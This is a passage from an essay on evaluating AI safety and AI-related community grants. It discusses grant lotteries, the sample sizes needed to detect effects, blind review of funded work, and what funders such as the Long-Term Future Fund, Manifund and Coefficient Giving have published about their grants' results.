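| 60 | 41 | 0.57 |
| 163 | 163 | 0.31 |
| 163 | 437 | 0.26 |

The third row shows what the Alignment Project could have achieved if it had drawn its 60 grants at random from its shortlist of 101. The last two rows show the same for the People-First AI Fund's 2026 call, if the OpenAI Foundation had drawn its 163 grants from 326 or 600 acceptable applicants. Following more of the applicants who lost the draw improves the study without requiring the foundation to make more grants.

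These are the best cases, because a sensible funder wouldn't choose its favourites at random. If the Alignment Project had funded its top 40 outright and drawn the other 20 at random from the remaining 61, it could have detected only effects of about 0.76 or more.

Real effects may be much smaller. The NIH grants added one paper. If the standard deviation among scientists were 10 papers, which is a guess, that would be an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and a study would need about 1,570 people in each group to detect it. A single round of either fund would almost certainly miss an effect that small, so neither its managers nor its critics should then announce that the grants had failed. The managers could pool results from several years, or run the same lottery with other funders and agree on what to measure.

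Averages are also a poor guide when a few projects matter far more than the rest. Suppose grants raise the share of projects that produce an important new method from 2% to 5%. With 60 projects in each group, there is still about a one-in-four chance that the funded group will not produce more of these methods than the unfunded group.

Time is the other constraint. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical trial, for a large British health funder, of whether lotteries choose better research than panels do. To detect an effect of 0.4 with 90% power, the trial would need 132 funded studies in each group. The funder would take more than seven years to award enough grants, and the effect on patients wouldn't be clear until about year 17. Results could come sooner in AI safety, since a developer can adopt a new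 safety test within weeks. But even a five-year evaluation would assess work on models that nobody used any more.

### Reading the work without the funder's name

Lotteries and near-miss studies allow a fair comparison, but evaluators still have to choose which outcomes to compare. Experts can judge things that citation counts miss, such as whether a test would catch a dangerous model. But they may rate work more generously if a famous funder supported it, so they should judge it without knowing who funded it.

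An evaluator could wait three years, then ask both the funded applicants and the borderline rejected ones for their best work from that period. Unpublished reports and failed experiments should count too. After removing names, acknowledgements and logos, the evaluator would give each piece to three reviewers. Each reviewer would judge whether the result is correct, whether it was new to specialists, and whether a developer or regulator has changed its practice because of it or has good reason to. Applicants who produced nothing would stay in the comparison, with the lowest score.

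If three reviewers each spent three hours on each of 100 pieces, at $150 an hour, the reviews would cost $135,000, a little over 1% of a $10 million fund like OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants.

Even with names removed, reviewers will recognise some of the papers because AI safety is a small field. The evaluator can ask them to guess each paper's author and funder, then check whether the results change when reviews with correct guesses are excluded. Removing a developer's name also doesn't undo the publicity it gave the work. A method may have become popular because a large company promoted it, and a reviewer three years later will mostly notice that it is widely used.

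A funder that uses blind review still needs a comparison group. If reviewers see only funded work and rate it excellent, the funder learns that it chose good people, but not whether its money helped them.

### Unrestricted grants with different goals

The People-First AI Fund supports orchestras, legal aid offices and newsrooms, which have no output in common. If the OpenAI Foundation asked them all to report how many people they taught about AI, they would have a reason to do more of that teaching. The grants would still be unrestricted on paper, but in practice they would be closer to project grants.

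One solution is to judge each recipient by its own aims without showing the people who award the money whose results are whose. Before the grant begins, the recipient tells an independent evaluator what it hopes will be different in two years, and the evaluator records how likely that seems. Two years later, the evaluator rates the result as better than expected, about as expected, or worse. If the Pittsburgh youth orchestra drops its rehearsal app and buys instruments instead, it explains why, and the evaluator judges what the instruments achieved. The foundation sees the whole group's results without names, so directors can answer honestly without worrying about losing the next grant.

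The evaluator could also study a random sample in depth. Visiting 16 of the 163 recipients and paying each $1,000 for its time would cost $16,000 plus the evaluator's fees. The evaluator would learn how these organisations used the money, including any the foundation wouldn't choose to publicise. However, the sample would be too small to give a reliable success rate. If eight of the 16 grants had gone well, the true share among all 163 could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. To estimate that share to within about 10 percentage points, the evaluator would need a sample of about 60.

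Without any extra reporting, public tax returns can show whether grant recipients survived and built up reserves, but not whether, for example, a tenant got better advice from one of them. Surveys of grantees add detail, but gratitude may bias their answers. To learn whether clients benefited, an evaluator has to ask them, and preferably also ask clients of similar organisations that missed out on a grant in a lottery.

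A funder that runs its own programmes could compare them with unrestricted grants of the same cost, just as the Rwandan trials compared programmes with cash. The OpenAI Foundation is well placed to try this because it plans to run some of its economic programmes directly.

### What safety funders have published

Sempere's review of the Long-Term Future Fund is one of the few public attempts to count the failures among a safety funder's grants. It assesses 23 grants from late 2018 and early 2019, at least two years after the fund awarded them.

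| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. The outcomes of another six were unknown, and if all six had also gone well, the share would be 74%. Those six received 36% of the money, so the missing information matters more than any of the ratings. Sempere relied mainly on short internet searches, and warns that some grantees with little online had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Sempere also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

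Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better. That is a reason to give people freedom based on their record, though doing so would shut out newcomers who can't afford to work unpaid first. Sempere suggested the many disappointments might even mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The review had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of the successes depended on the grant.

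Sempere kept most of the individual assessments private, partly to spare researchers whose risky projects had failed. A funder could respect that concern and still publish the totals every year. The Long-Term Future Fund now seems to disclose less than it did. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of who pays for safety work, notes that the fund hasn't posted even a list of payouts in a long time.

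Manifund is a platform that gives individuals budgets to award as they like. Its 2026 fundraising appeal, *Regranting in 2026*, argues that because a few grants produce most of the benefit, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". Its main example is $143,000 given in 2023 to help start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats its grant as an early investment now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all such grants.

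One great success can fairly make up for many failures, but the calculation assumes that Timaeus would never have got started without Manifund. If there was more than about a one-in-three chance that another funder would have stepped in, the expected value of Manifund's contribution falls below $5.2 million. The $160 million also measures another funder's confidence, not harm prevented. The research Williams describes gives another reason for doubt, because winning one grant helps people win the next even when they are no better than those who narrowly lost.

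Some of Manifund's other examples show results that are closer to reducing harm. It gave $190,000 to a project by a doctoral student and an undergraduate, who paid consultants to help write about 3,600 questions on hazardous knowledge. Manifund says these questions became the standard test in research on making models forget dangerous information. It also gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, whose tools for studying the inside of models are now used at DeepMind and Anthropic. In both cases researchers changed what they do, which is better evidence of success than a large later grant. Manifund publishes a list of every grant, so an outsider could draw a random sample and check how typical these successes are.

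Coefficient Giving has given out much more money with less public scrutiny. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that it made 226 safety grants in 2025, worth about $400 million. The grants Sempere reviewed were worth 0.2% of that. There is no readily available public retrospective on what Coefficient Giving's safety grants have achieved, though it may well have internal ones. It usually finds recipients through its own research, so for many grants it has no rejected applicants to follow. It could still use blind review, or occasionally draw lots between two groups its staff thought equally promising.

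The developers and their partners have mostly published lists of recipients and descriptions of planned work. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of its Fast Grants, more than two years after it was due to choose the recipients. One result of the AI Safety Fund is the Virology Capabilities Test, but there seems to be no public assessment of the fund as a whole. It is too early to expect much from the Alignment Project, which named its first grantees in February 2026.

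The OpenAI Foundation said its 2026 call for community organisations built on what it had learned from the first round. It doesn't seem to have published a study of those first 208 grants, which were less than a year old at the time. It could still compare those grantees with the applicants it narrowly rejected, if it kept the reviewers' scores and the rejected applicants agree to take part.
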